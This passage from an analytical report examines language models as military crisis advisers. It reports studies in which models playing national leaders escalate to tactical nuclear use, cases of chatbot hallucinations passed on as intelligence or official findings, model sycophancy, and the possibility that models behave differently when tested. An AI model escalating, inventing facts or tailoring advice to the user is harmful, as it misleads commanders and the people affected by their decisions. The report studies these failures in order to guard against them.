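The most recent models in these detailed studies are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Without seeing the other's choice, each then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a move with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident.

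Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident worsened an already severe choice. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

The clearest change came with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games (apparently one of six) and in every game with a deadline (apparently eight). It won none of its open-ended games against the other models and 75% of those with a deadline. These counts are small, and Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenario. Still, crisis planning nearly always has a deadline, and a headquarters that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would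 have expected a restrained adviser.

The prompts probably account for some of the aggression. They described one leader as tolerant of risk, and one scenario described the rising power's opportunity as possibly its last. The refusal to concede is harder to assess because all three models showed it. Comparing the models with each other can't reveal a bias they share, and Payne's game had no human players to compare them with.

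### Comparison with expert players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used the wargame from which Shrivastava and colleagues adapted theirs. It compared the choices of 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with those of teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The game offered 21 actions and had no best answer.

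GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. "About as often" means that the study found no statistically significant difference, which does not show that the rates were equal.

The models were more hawkish than the experts in some ways and more cautious in others. In the first move, all the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting. The gap was clearer when the first move was de-escalation. After that start, 65% of expert teams turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and about 85% for the other two models.

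Instructions had effects that an official would not expect. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o only became less inclined to hold fire. But describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model. Staff could therefore write a careful role description and wrongly assume that it had changed the advice.

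These models are also out of date, and the experts leaned towards an American view of the crisis. The method is still useful because it can detect a bias that every model shares.

### Agreement with the user

A model that tends to agree with its user can give two commanders opposite advice on the same facts. This tendency may come partly from the stage of training that rewards answers human raters prefer, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

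This fault has the least evidence in crisis advice. None of the studies by Shrivastava, Jensen, Drinkall, Payne, Lamparth and their colleagues had a user state a preference to the model. The closest case is the CAE and Dstl assistant, which went along with a request for armed units that didn't exist. Lamparth and colleagues did find that their simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when the prompt told them to discuss their options, but that is a different problem from agreeing with a user.

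In a simple test, researchers could put the evacuation question to a model in three versions: one with no preference, one in which the commander favours going tonight and one in which the commander favours waiting. If the model recommended going tonight in 60% of runs of the neutral version, 90% of the second version and 30% of the third, the commander's opinion would have shifted the advice by up to 60 percentage points. Repeating only the second version would give a steady 90% and make the model look reliable.

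A model that repeats the commander's view does harm when the commander treats its answer as a second opinion. Suppose the commander is right 70% of the time when choosing between two options. If an independent adviser with the same record agrees, the chance that they are right rises to about 84%. If the model only repeats the commander's view, the chance stays at 70%, though the commander will probably feel more confident.

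### How far the objections hold

Simulated crises may not predict the advice a model gives to real staff. This limitation is serious for the studies by Payne and Drinkall, in which models acted as governments and no officer could reject a bad idea, so their rates of nuclear use and civilian strikes do not estimate how often a model would recommend these actions to a headquarters. Jensen and Shrivastava and their colleagues came closer to real use by asking for recommendations, though without the intelligence reports and follow-up questions of a real crisis. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, a possibility raised by the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). The limitation is a much weaker objection to findings of random variation, because the software picks tokens in the same way whether the crisis is real or invented.

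Critics can also argue that the prompts produced the results, which is clearly true of some of them. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked far less warlike once it had a middle option. Prompts affect comparisons between models that received the same prompt less than they affect absolute rates, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's very different rankings show that they can still affect these comparisons. But prompts can shape advice in a headquarters in the same way. An officer who asks a model which of three strikes to order will probably get a strike, and the commander who reads the recommendation may never learn that the question omitted the option of waiting.

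Human experts also disagree, and Lamparth's teams did not all make the same choices. None of these studies measured how much an expert's advice changes when they are asked the same question a week later, so officers may be no more consistent than a model. Variation alone therefore doesn't show that a model is a worse adviser than a person, but it does make a single answer from a model less informative than a staff meeting, where a commander can hear two officers disagree and ask each of them why.

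## How well people catch the errors

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation was due to begin. At least one person had a chance to catch it before the aircraft took off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

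### The Chinese cargo ship

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, started with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot's answer was that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Retellings of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got its material. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals). According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both. An analyst who had chosen the intercepts could have compared them with the chatbot's answer, whereas one whose software fetched them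 may never have read them.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which probably made the error harder to catch. In a report, the claim looks like the conclusion of a trained person who has weighed the sources, whereas a reader looking at a chat window can see the question and knows that a machine answered it.

The report circulated within the military, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

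Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that they reviewed the original data and found inconsistencies. If so, they caught the error by checking the data behind the report. The published accounts don't explain what prompted this check, so it is unclear whether it was a safeguard applied before every boarding or the military was lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious.

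### What is still unknown about the ship

The account comes entirely from four anonymous people. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and nobody has published the ship's name or the date. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot's conclusion as made up, but it is hard to be sure without knowing the cargo. The chatbot may have hallucinated the components or misread a real item with both civilian and nuclear uses. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a newer model would have made the same mistake. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

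Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had not replied to the news agency AFP when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official sent a statement to the news site behind The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story, declined to discuss specific intelligence reports, and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

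Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, and IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). The senators relied on press reports, so their letter does not independently confirm the incident. They wrote that no intelligence product sent out should contain AI-generated errors, a standard that no human reviewer is likely to meet.

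No one seems to have announced an inquiry into the ship by late October. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October, but it covered the Pentagon's oversight of AI in general. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

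One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no count. The ship case doesn't provide an error rate either. Errors go unrecorded unless somebody catches them or they do visible damage. Experiments can partly fill this gap because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there are.

### Automation bias in experiments

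Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's conclusion about the cargo made an error of commission. An officer who misses a closure because a model's summary of the harbour's standing orders left it out makes an error of omission.

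In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Half of the students also had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention, and they knew that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges could not. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed the correct reading.

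Students responding to gauge alarms are doing a different task from officers checking a written argument, but doctors make the same mistakes in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

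| Radiologists | % correct when the suggestion was right | % correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

The radiologists might have misread some of the second group of scans without any suggestion, so the machine's suggestions may not account for the whole difference. In the first column, where the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. A headquarters that tested a tool only on problems it handles well would therefore conclude that a junior officer could review its output as well as a senior one.

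Experiments that use errors from a language model are newer. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on the affected cases may have been about twice as large. The trial was small, but it comes closest to the situation of a staff officer reading a fluent answer about a familiar subject.

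### The nine-country survey and the evidence on officials

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting. They surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers.

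How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

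If the pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving them from mild distrust to the stage where they trust too much. Many GenAI.mil users must be at roughly that stage. This inference is loose, though, because the respondents were civilians with nothing at stake, the task was recognising aircraft, and the advice was a short identification readable at a glance.

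However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, which may have made participants warier of algorithms. The study also doesn't show that officials catch bad advice, because it compared two sources of advice and participants could have trusted both too much.

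Trials of officials using language models at work have mostly measured time and satisfaction. In the UK Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot, published in 2025, about a fifth of the users surveyed said they had noticed a hallucination and roughly twice as many said they had not. The second group includes people whose output had no hallucinations and people who missed them, and a survey can't separate the two. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives serving officers model-written plans with known faults and counts how many they find.

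### Who gains from the model, and who can check it

Specialists found the models' output redundant because they already knew the material, according to an account of officers using models in planning exercises in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. A page on how to load a ship is of little use to a logistics officer but very useful to an infantry officer who has to plan the loading. However, the logistics officer is the one who would notice if the page left out the vehicles' fuel.

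An experiment with management consultants also found that weaker performers gained more. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic tasks, with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had started below average improved their scores by 43%, and those who had started above average improved theirs by 17%.

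The researchers also designed a task on which the model would probably mislead people. The right answer depended on reading interview notes alongside a spreadsheet that seemed to support a different answer. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short briefing on how to use it. GPT-4 is now old and a current model would probably solve this task, but it will mislead people on other tasks, and its users won't know in advance which ones.

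Several of CNN's sources said that younger intelligence analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and older officials have often said the same about new tools. But it fits the radiologists' results, in which wrong suggestions affected the least experienced most.

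Experience helps, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. The warning on GenAI.mil to double-check everything is one such instruction.

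Reviewers are most useful when they know something the model doesn't. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the system to begin with, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the system was better. So a navy gets little from having a generalist approve a model's tide calculations, but may get a great deal from review by a pilot who has taken ships into the harbour in question.

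Using a smaller staff can reduce expert checking. The Army reports that nine writers produced an operations order in six weeks, and it counts the smaller staff as a gain. A traditional staff would have included engineers, medical planners and logisticians, who check one another's sections while writing their own. The public record does not show whether the nine writers consulted such specialists.

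### What one reviewer lets through

A reasonably good reviewer can still let errors through. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 of the wrong ones, lets the other 40 through, and mistakenly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 60 | 100 |
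| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 recommendations that the reviewer accepts, 40 are wrong, an error rate of 4.5%, down from 10% before review. But an official who knows only that a person has approved each recommendation may assume that the rate is close to zero. The reviewer also rejects 45 good recommendations, 43% of all those rejected, and in a rescue, rejecting a good plan can do as much harm as accepting a bad one.

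If two reviewers each catch 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and their misses are independent, the second will catch about 24 of the 40 that the first missed, leaving 16. But two people who read the same finished report tend to miss the same errors, so the second reviewer will probably catch fewer than 24. Extra drafts of a plan also depend on independent errors.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 errors can be spotted from the text alone, such as a total that doesn't add up or a ship that is in two places at once. The other 30, such as a wrong depth or a misidentified cargo, can be found only by checking the sources. The first reviewer read only the text and caught 60 of the 70 visible errors and none of the other 30. A second reviewer of equal skill who also reads only the text will catch about nine of the ten remaining visible errors and none of the 30. If the second reviewer instead checks the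 sources and catches 60% of the 40 remaining errors, they will find 24.

| Review | Wrong recommendations still accepted | All accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer only | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| Plus a second reader of the report | 31 | 843 | 3.7% |
| Plus a reviewer who returns to the sources | 16 | 828 | 1.9% |

(Each second reviewer is assumed to reject 5% of the good recommendations as well, which is another 43.)

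The second reader removes nine errors but also 43 good recommendations. A third and a fourth reader would remove even fewer errors for each good recommendation lost, since they could never get below 30 errors however carefully they read. In the case of the Chinese ship, everyone who read only the polished report was in the same position as this second reader. The number of people who had seen the report may even have made it more convincing.

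The example assumes that the second reader tries as hard as the first, which may be too optimistic because each can leave the work to the other. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated their flight experiment with two-person crews. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often participants followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed what the aid had missed.

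### Better models and tired reviewers

A more accurate model makes the reviewer's job duller and probably harder. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. People missed the object 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Checking a plan differs from searching a picture, but a reviewer who has approved 200 correct paragraphs in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

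Suppose the model in the invented example improves, so that only 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer still rejects 5% of the good ones, which is now 49. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, eight get through, but about 80% of the reviewer's objections are now mistaken, and colleagues will point this out. If the reviewer then relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, 16 get through, or 1.7% of the accepted recommendations. The official would then receive two-fifths as many errors as before, even though the model makes only a fifth as many.

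The better model is still preferable to a worse one that keeps people more alert. The danger is in giving it more consequential work because people check its output, when that check has become weaker. The share of errors a reviewer caught with last year's model can't be assumed to apply to this year's.

### Deloitte in Canberra

Two public-sector cases outside defence are better documented than the case of the Chinese ship. In both, anyone who thought to check the false statement could have done so easily.

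Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found that it cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. One of the non-existent works was a book attributed to a law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field.

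Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not publicly say that the model had produced the false references, but that is the most likely explanation, since such errors are typical of these models.

Several people at Deloitte and in the department had presumably read the report. Rudge caught the invented book because he knew the field well enough to find it absurd, and he could read the report only because it was public. A classified plan has no outside readers, so an error that the staff miss in their own review stays in the plan until somebody acts on it.

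A reader who finds that some of a report's evidence is invented has no quick way to tell which conclusions relied on it. The reader then trusts the rest of the report less, even though a recommendation can still be sound when one of its footnotes is bad.

### A football match that never took place

The second case led to an operational decision. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence included an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

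Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI, and blamed the mistake on a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

An up-to-date fixture list would have exposed the error in a minute. More worrying for a headquarters, the chief constable did not know where the statement had come from, even after Parliament had asked him. Once someone copies a sentence from a chatbot into a briefing, it looks like every other sentence there, so a senior officer who wants to concentrate on the doubtful ones can't tell which they are.

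The false match was one item among several, and the advisory group might have reached the same decision without it. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found signs of confirmation bias: the force had looked for evidence to support a view it already held. This would help explain why nobody checked the match, since it fitted the case for a ban and people check facts less carefully when the facts suit them. A commander who already suspects a ship of smuggling could make the same mistake with a report that confirms the suspicion.

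### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Officials who promote these tools usually state the time saved without subtracting the time needed for checking. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. It is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft against its source papers. Critics object that proper checking would take up most of the time saved.

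Whether they are right depends on how many claims need checking and how long each one takes. Suppose Michael's report contains 300 factual claims. If someone can check each against its source in ten minutes, the checking takes 50 hours and the whole job 55, far below 200. The saving disappears only if each claim takes an average of 39 minutes. Checking a claim with a page reference to a document on the same computer will take much less than that, but checking one that rests on a phone call to another command could take a day.

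This comparison makes the model look slightly worse than it should, because it leaves out the review that a report written by people also needs. It also leaves out what staff learn by writing the report. Staff who spend 200 hours on one read the sources along the way and can answer a senator's question about them afterwards, which someone who has spent five hours with a draft usually can't do.

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well save such people time. But self-reports are unreliable whichever tool people use, and most of the Pentagon's figures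 for time saved seem to be estimates by users or officials.

The objection is strongest when a specialist checks a long draft on a familiar subject, because the specialist could have written much of it in the same time. It is much weaker when the decision depends on one or two claims. An intelligence report on a ship may run to several pages, but the decision to board depended on one claim about what was in the hold. An analyst would have needed hours at most to compare that claim with the manifest and the intercepts, which is much less effort than launching aircraft and assembling a boarding team. Similarly, a planner with an hour to check a draft evacuation order can skip the paragraphs on command arrangements and look up the depth at the pier.

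Choosing which claims to check takes skill, and it takes time that headquarters may not allow. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the spread of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. If an analyst who used to write two reports a day now has to write six, the hours saved on drafting go into the extra four, and each report gets less checking than it did before AI, even if checking would be worth the time.

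## Testing a model and checking its output before a plan is used

A headquarters that lacks the time to check everything needs to know how often a model makes mistakes in the kind of work the headquarters does, and it can find out only by testing the model before anyone relies on it. Validation means showing by tests that a system is good enough for a stated use. Verification means checking one output against sources, rules or calculation. A headquarters needs both, because a model that passed every test can still give the wrong depth for a pier, and an officer who finds no fault in one plan learns very little about whether the next will be correct.

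### Setting up the test

The stated use has to be narrow enough for experts to test, such as drafting workable schedules for moving up to 1,000 people out of the ports of one region, rather than "support for planning". The headquarters should also define serious errors and set an acceptable rate before it sees any results, because people tend to dismiss failures as minor afterwards. It might define a serious error as one that would strand people, ground a ship or break a legal limit if staff followed the plan as written, and accept a rate of up to 1%. It can count lesser errors, such as misspelt call signs, separately.

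Domain experts then write the test cases. These have to be new, since the model may have been trained on published exercises, and they should be as messy as real work. The best result in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment came from data that had been tidied. Some cases might include an amended standing order, a missing tide table or a request that mentions a nonexistent boat.

Human staff should plan some of the same cases as the model, and the experts should mark all the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. A model that fails one time in four may still be useful if staff under the same time pressure fail half the time, as they did in DASH-3. Someone has to put all the plans into one template before marking, since markers may recognise a model's style. The markers should also work separately, as in *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), where two experts rated a model's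 answers without seeing each other's marks or those of the models that were also judging.

Each case needs several runs because the output varies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this variation in a small model's refusals of harmful requests. A single run matched the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. For plans, it is safer to count the share of runs with a serious error, because a majority standard would pass a model that leaves the hospital patients behind in one run out of five. A fault that frequent has a 49% chance of appearing at least once in three runs and an 89% chance in ten.

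The testers should also reword each case. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), an Air University paper on when commanders can trust a language model, cites tests in which researchers changed the wording of prompts. The weakest models' answers kept an average of 88% of their similarity in meaning, and the best kept nearly 98%. Even 98% may not be enough for a plan, because an answer could change a safety distance from 1,000 metres to 500 and otherwise stay almost the same.

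When the supplier updates the model, the headquarters has to run the test again, ideally on cases held back from earlier tests. Staff who have spent weeks adjusting their prompts to fix failures on the old cases can expect good results on those cases even if the new model is poor.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the model plans 300 representative cases and the experts find no serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Because this is below 5%, the result supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The usual shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the exact minimum at 299 trials for a 1% limit and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

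With an error rate of 1%, a headquarters that acted on 500 such plans a year could still expect up to five serious errors, before any checking. Good models will also often fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. After a single failure, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 473 cases with no more than that one failure to support 1% again. A clean result from correcting the prompt and rerunning the same 300 cases would be much weaker evidence, because those cases are no longer unseen.

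Repeated runs don't count as extra cases. If the 300 trials are really 30 cases run ten times each, and the model either always or never fails a given case, the headquarters has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in AI developers' own safety reports. For example, an OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, and the paper notes that a reported 0% means little without the number of trials.

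It is just as important that the test cases are representative. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that three small models' failures on school mathematics problems followed systematic patterns and were not spread evenly. Suppose a planning model fails 20% of the time in strongly tidal harbours and never anywhere else. If ten of the 300 cases involve such harbours, the expected overall failure rate is 0.7%, well below the limit, and there is an 11% chance that the model passes all ten. A headquarters whose harbour is strongly tidal would then see one plan in five fail. Extra cases on suspected weak points help to find such faults, but testers should report those results separately because the extra cases do not represent the ordinary mix of work.

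Conventional error bars are misleading when a test finds no failures. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that 300 trials without a failure prove the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

### When the experts disagree

"No failures" really means that the experts noticed none. If they catch only 60% of serious errors, 300 apparently clean plans support a rate below about 1.7%, not 1%. One way to examine the marking is to have two experts mark the same plans. Suppose each accepts 70 out of 100 and they give the same verdict on 80. The numbers can fit together in only one way:

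| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 60 | 10 |
| First expert rejects | 10 | 20 |

Two people who each accepted 70% of the plans at random would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts improve on this. It divides their agreement beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

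A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these experts were about halfway between the two. Each rejected 30 plans, but only 20 of these were the same, so each expert accepted a third of the plans the other rejected. The model's pass rate is 60% if a plan needs both experts to accept it and 80% if it needs only one. When experts disagree this much, the headquarters would struggle to tell a model that is five points better than its staff from one that is five points worse.

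The two experts have to go through the 20 disputed plans together to find out why they disagreed, because the kappa doesn't show which of them is right or that either was careless. If one rejected a plan because of a sandbank the other didn't know about, the marking guide should mention it. If they disagree about how many hours to leave before a cyclone, the commander has to set a margin. The experts can then mark a new batch and see whether the kappa rises.

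Raw agreement can be just as high when the experts' marking is unreliable. If each expert accepts 90 of 100 plans and they again agree on 80, each accepts all ten plans that the other rejects. Kappa is then about −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Real experts don't do much better than the pair in the table. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts recorded whether answers to 101 tasks met each item on a list of criteria. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59. Judging a whole plan means checking many such items and deciding how much each one matters, so agreement could easily be lower.

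### Models as judges

If two experts each spend 20 minutes on every plan, marking 300 plans written by the model and 300 written by staff takes 400 hours of expert time. Having a second model mark the plans would take less of the experts' time.

On average, model judges agree with experts quite well. Two of the three models tested as judges in *PRBench* had kappas of about 0.60 with the experts, close to the 0.59 between experts. The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a kappa of 0.54. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from documents. On complex reasoning, models agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other, which is an easy standard to meet when the doctors disagree a lot.

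But a judge can agree with experts on nearly every plan and still miss the rare dangerous one. These averages don't show how often that happens. A judge can also be consistent and wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested judges for a dental hygiene coach, says its screening cannot establish whether any of them is correct without a human expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), based on a Polish exam in public procurement law, says the method "must not be mistaken for competence".

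One remedy is to have experts set the standards and the model only apply them. For *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions, three military law experts turned broad principles into checklists. Under proportionality, for instance, the judging model uses precedents to compare the expected military advantage with the expected harm to civilians. The checklists limit the model's discretion, but the model cannot flag a problem that the experts left out. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) looks for ways to improve AI grading in the practices of wargame umpires, who have long had to rule on plans with no known right answer.

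A headquarters can test the model it uses to judge plans by planting serious errors in sound plans and counting how many the model flags. The same test works for human markers.

### Tracing claims and redoing the sums

Validation gives the headquarters an error rate, but an officer reviewing a draft needs to know whether that particular draft is reliable. The first check is to trace each factual claim to a source. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool from the US contractor ASRC Federal that does part of this automatically. The tool breaks a model's answer into small statements, such as "pier – has depth – eight metres", searches a set of reference documents for each one, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small language model also assesses whether the answer is relevant, complete and free of opinion. The user receives the original text with the doubtful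 claims highlighted.

The company tested the tool on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions with answers, reference passages and labels marking which answers contain hallucinations. The tool identified correct and hallucinated answers 11% to 21% more accurately than the small model Llama 3.2 did on its own. The size of the gain is uncertain because the tests used random batches of 100, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Llama 3.2 is also a weak baseline, and if it was tested without the reference passages, much of the gain may come from access to them. The company reports that its experts largely agreed with the tool in an internal pilot.

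Tracing claims to their sources catches invented and misquoted facts. It doesn't catch a faithful copy of a source that is itself wrong or out of date, such as a standing order whose amendment nobody loaded. It checks only what the draft contains, so it can easily miss a harbour closure that the draft leaves out. It also might not have caught the error in the evacuation schedule that overran the harbour's closing time, because every claim in that schedule could have had a good source.

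Ordinary software can catch that kind of error by redoing the arithmetic. Suppose a draft has a patrol boat leave at 06:00 and start loading passengers at 08:30 on an island 75 nautical miles away. This requires a speed of 30 knots. If the boat's top speed is 25 knots, it arrives at 09:00 at the earliest, and everything that depends on its arrival is delayed by half an hour. The program has to take the top speed from the boat's record rather than the draft, because if the model invented a speed of 30 knots, the schedule would wrongly pass the check. A rule check works in the same way, by comparing the ship's draught with the charted depth and tide, or the departure time with the harbour order. These checks are exact and easy to run, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to write a check for.

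The staff should also record what the plan assumes and which parts came from a model. An entry such as "pier depth eight metres, from the model, unchecked" lets the next reader know to check the depth. West Midlands Police had no such record when its chief constable tried to explain the force's reference to a football match that never took place.

### IFPV: a plan tested against an opponent

Simulation can find faults that appear only when the parts of a plan interact. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Zhengzhou University in China that plans air attacks on a defended command centre and then simulates them.

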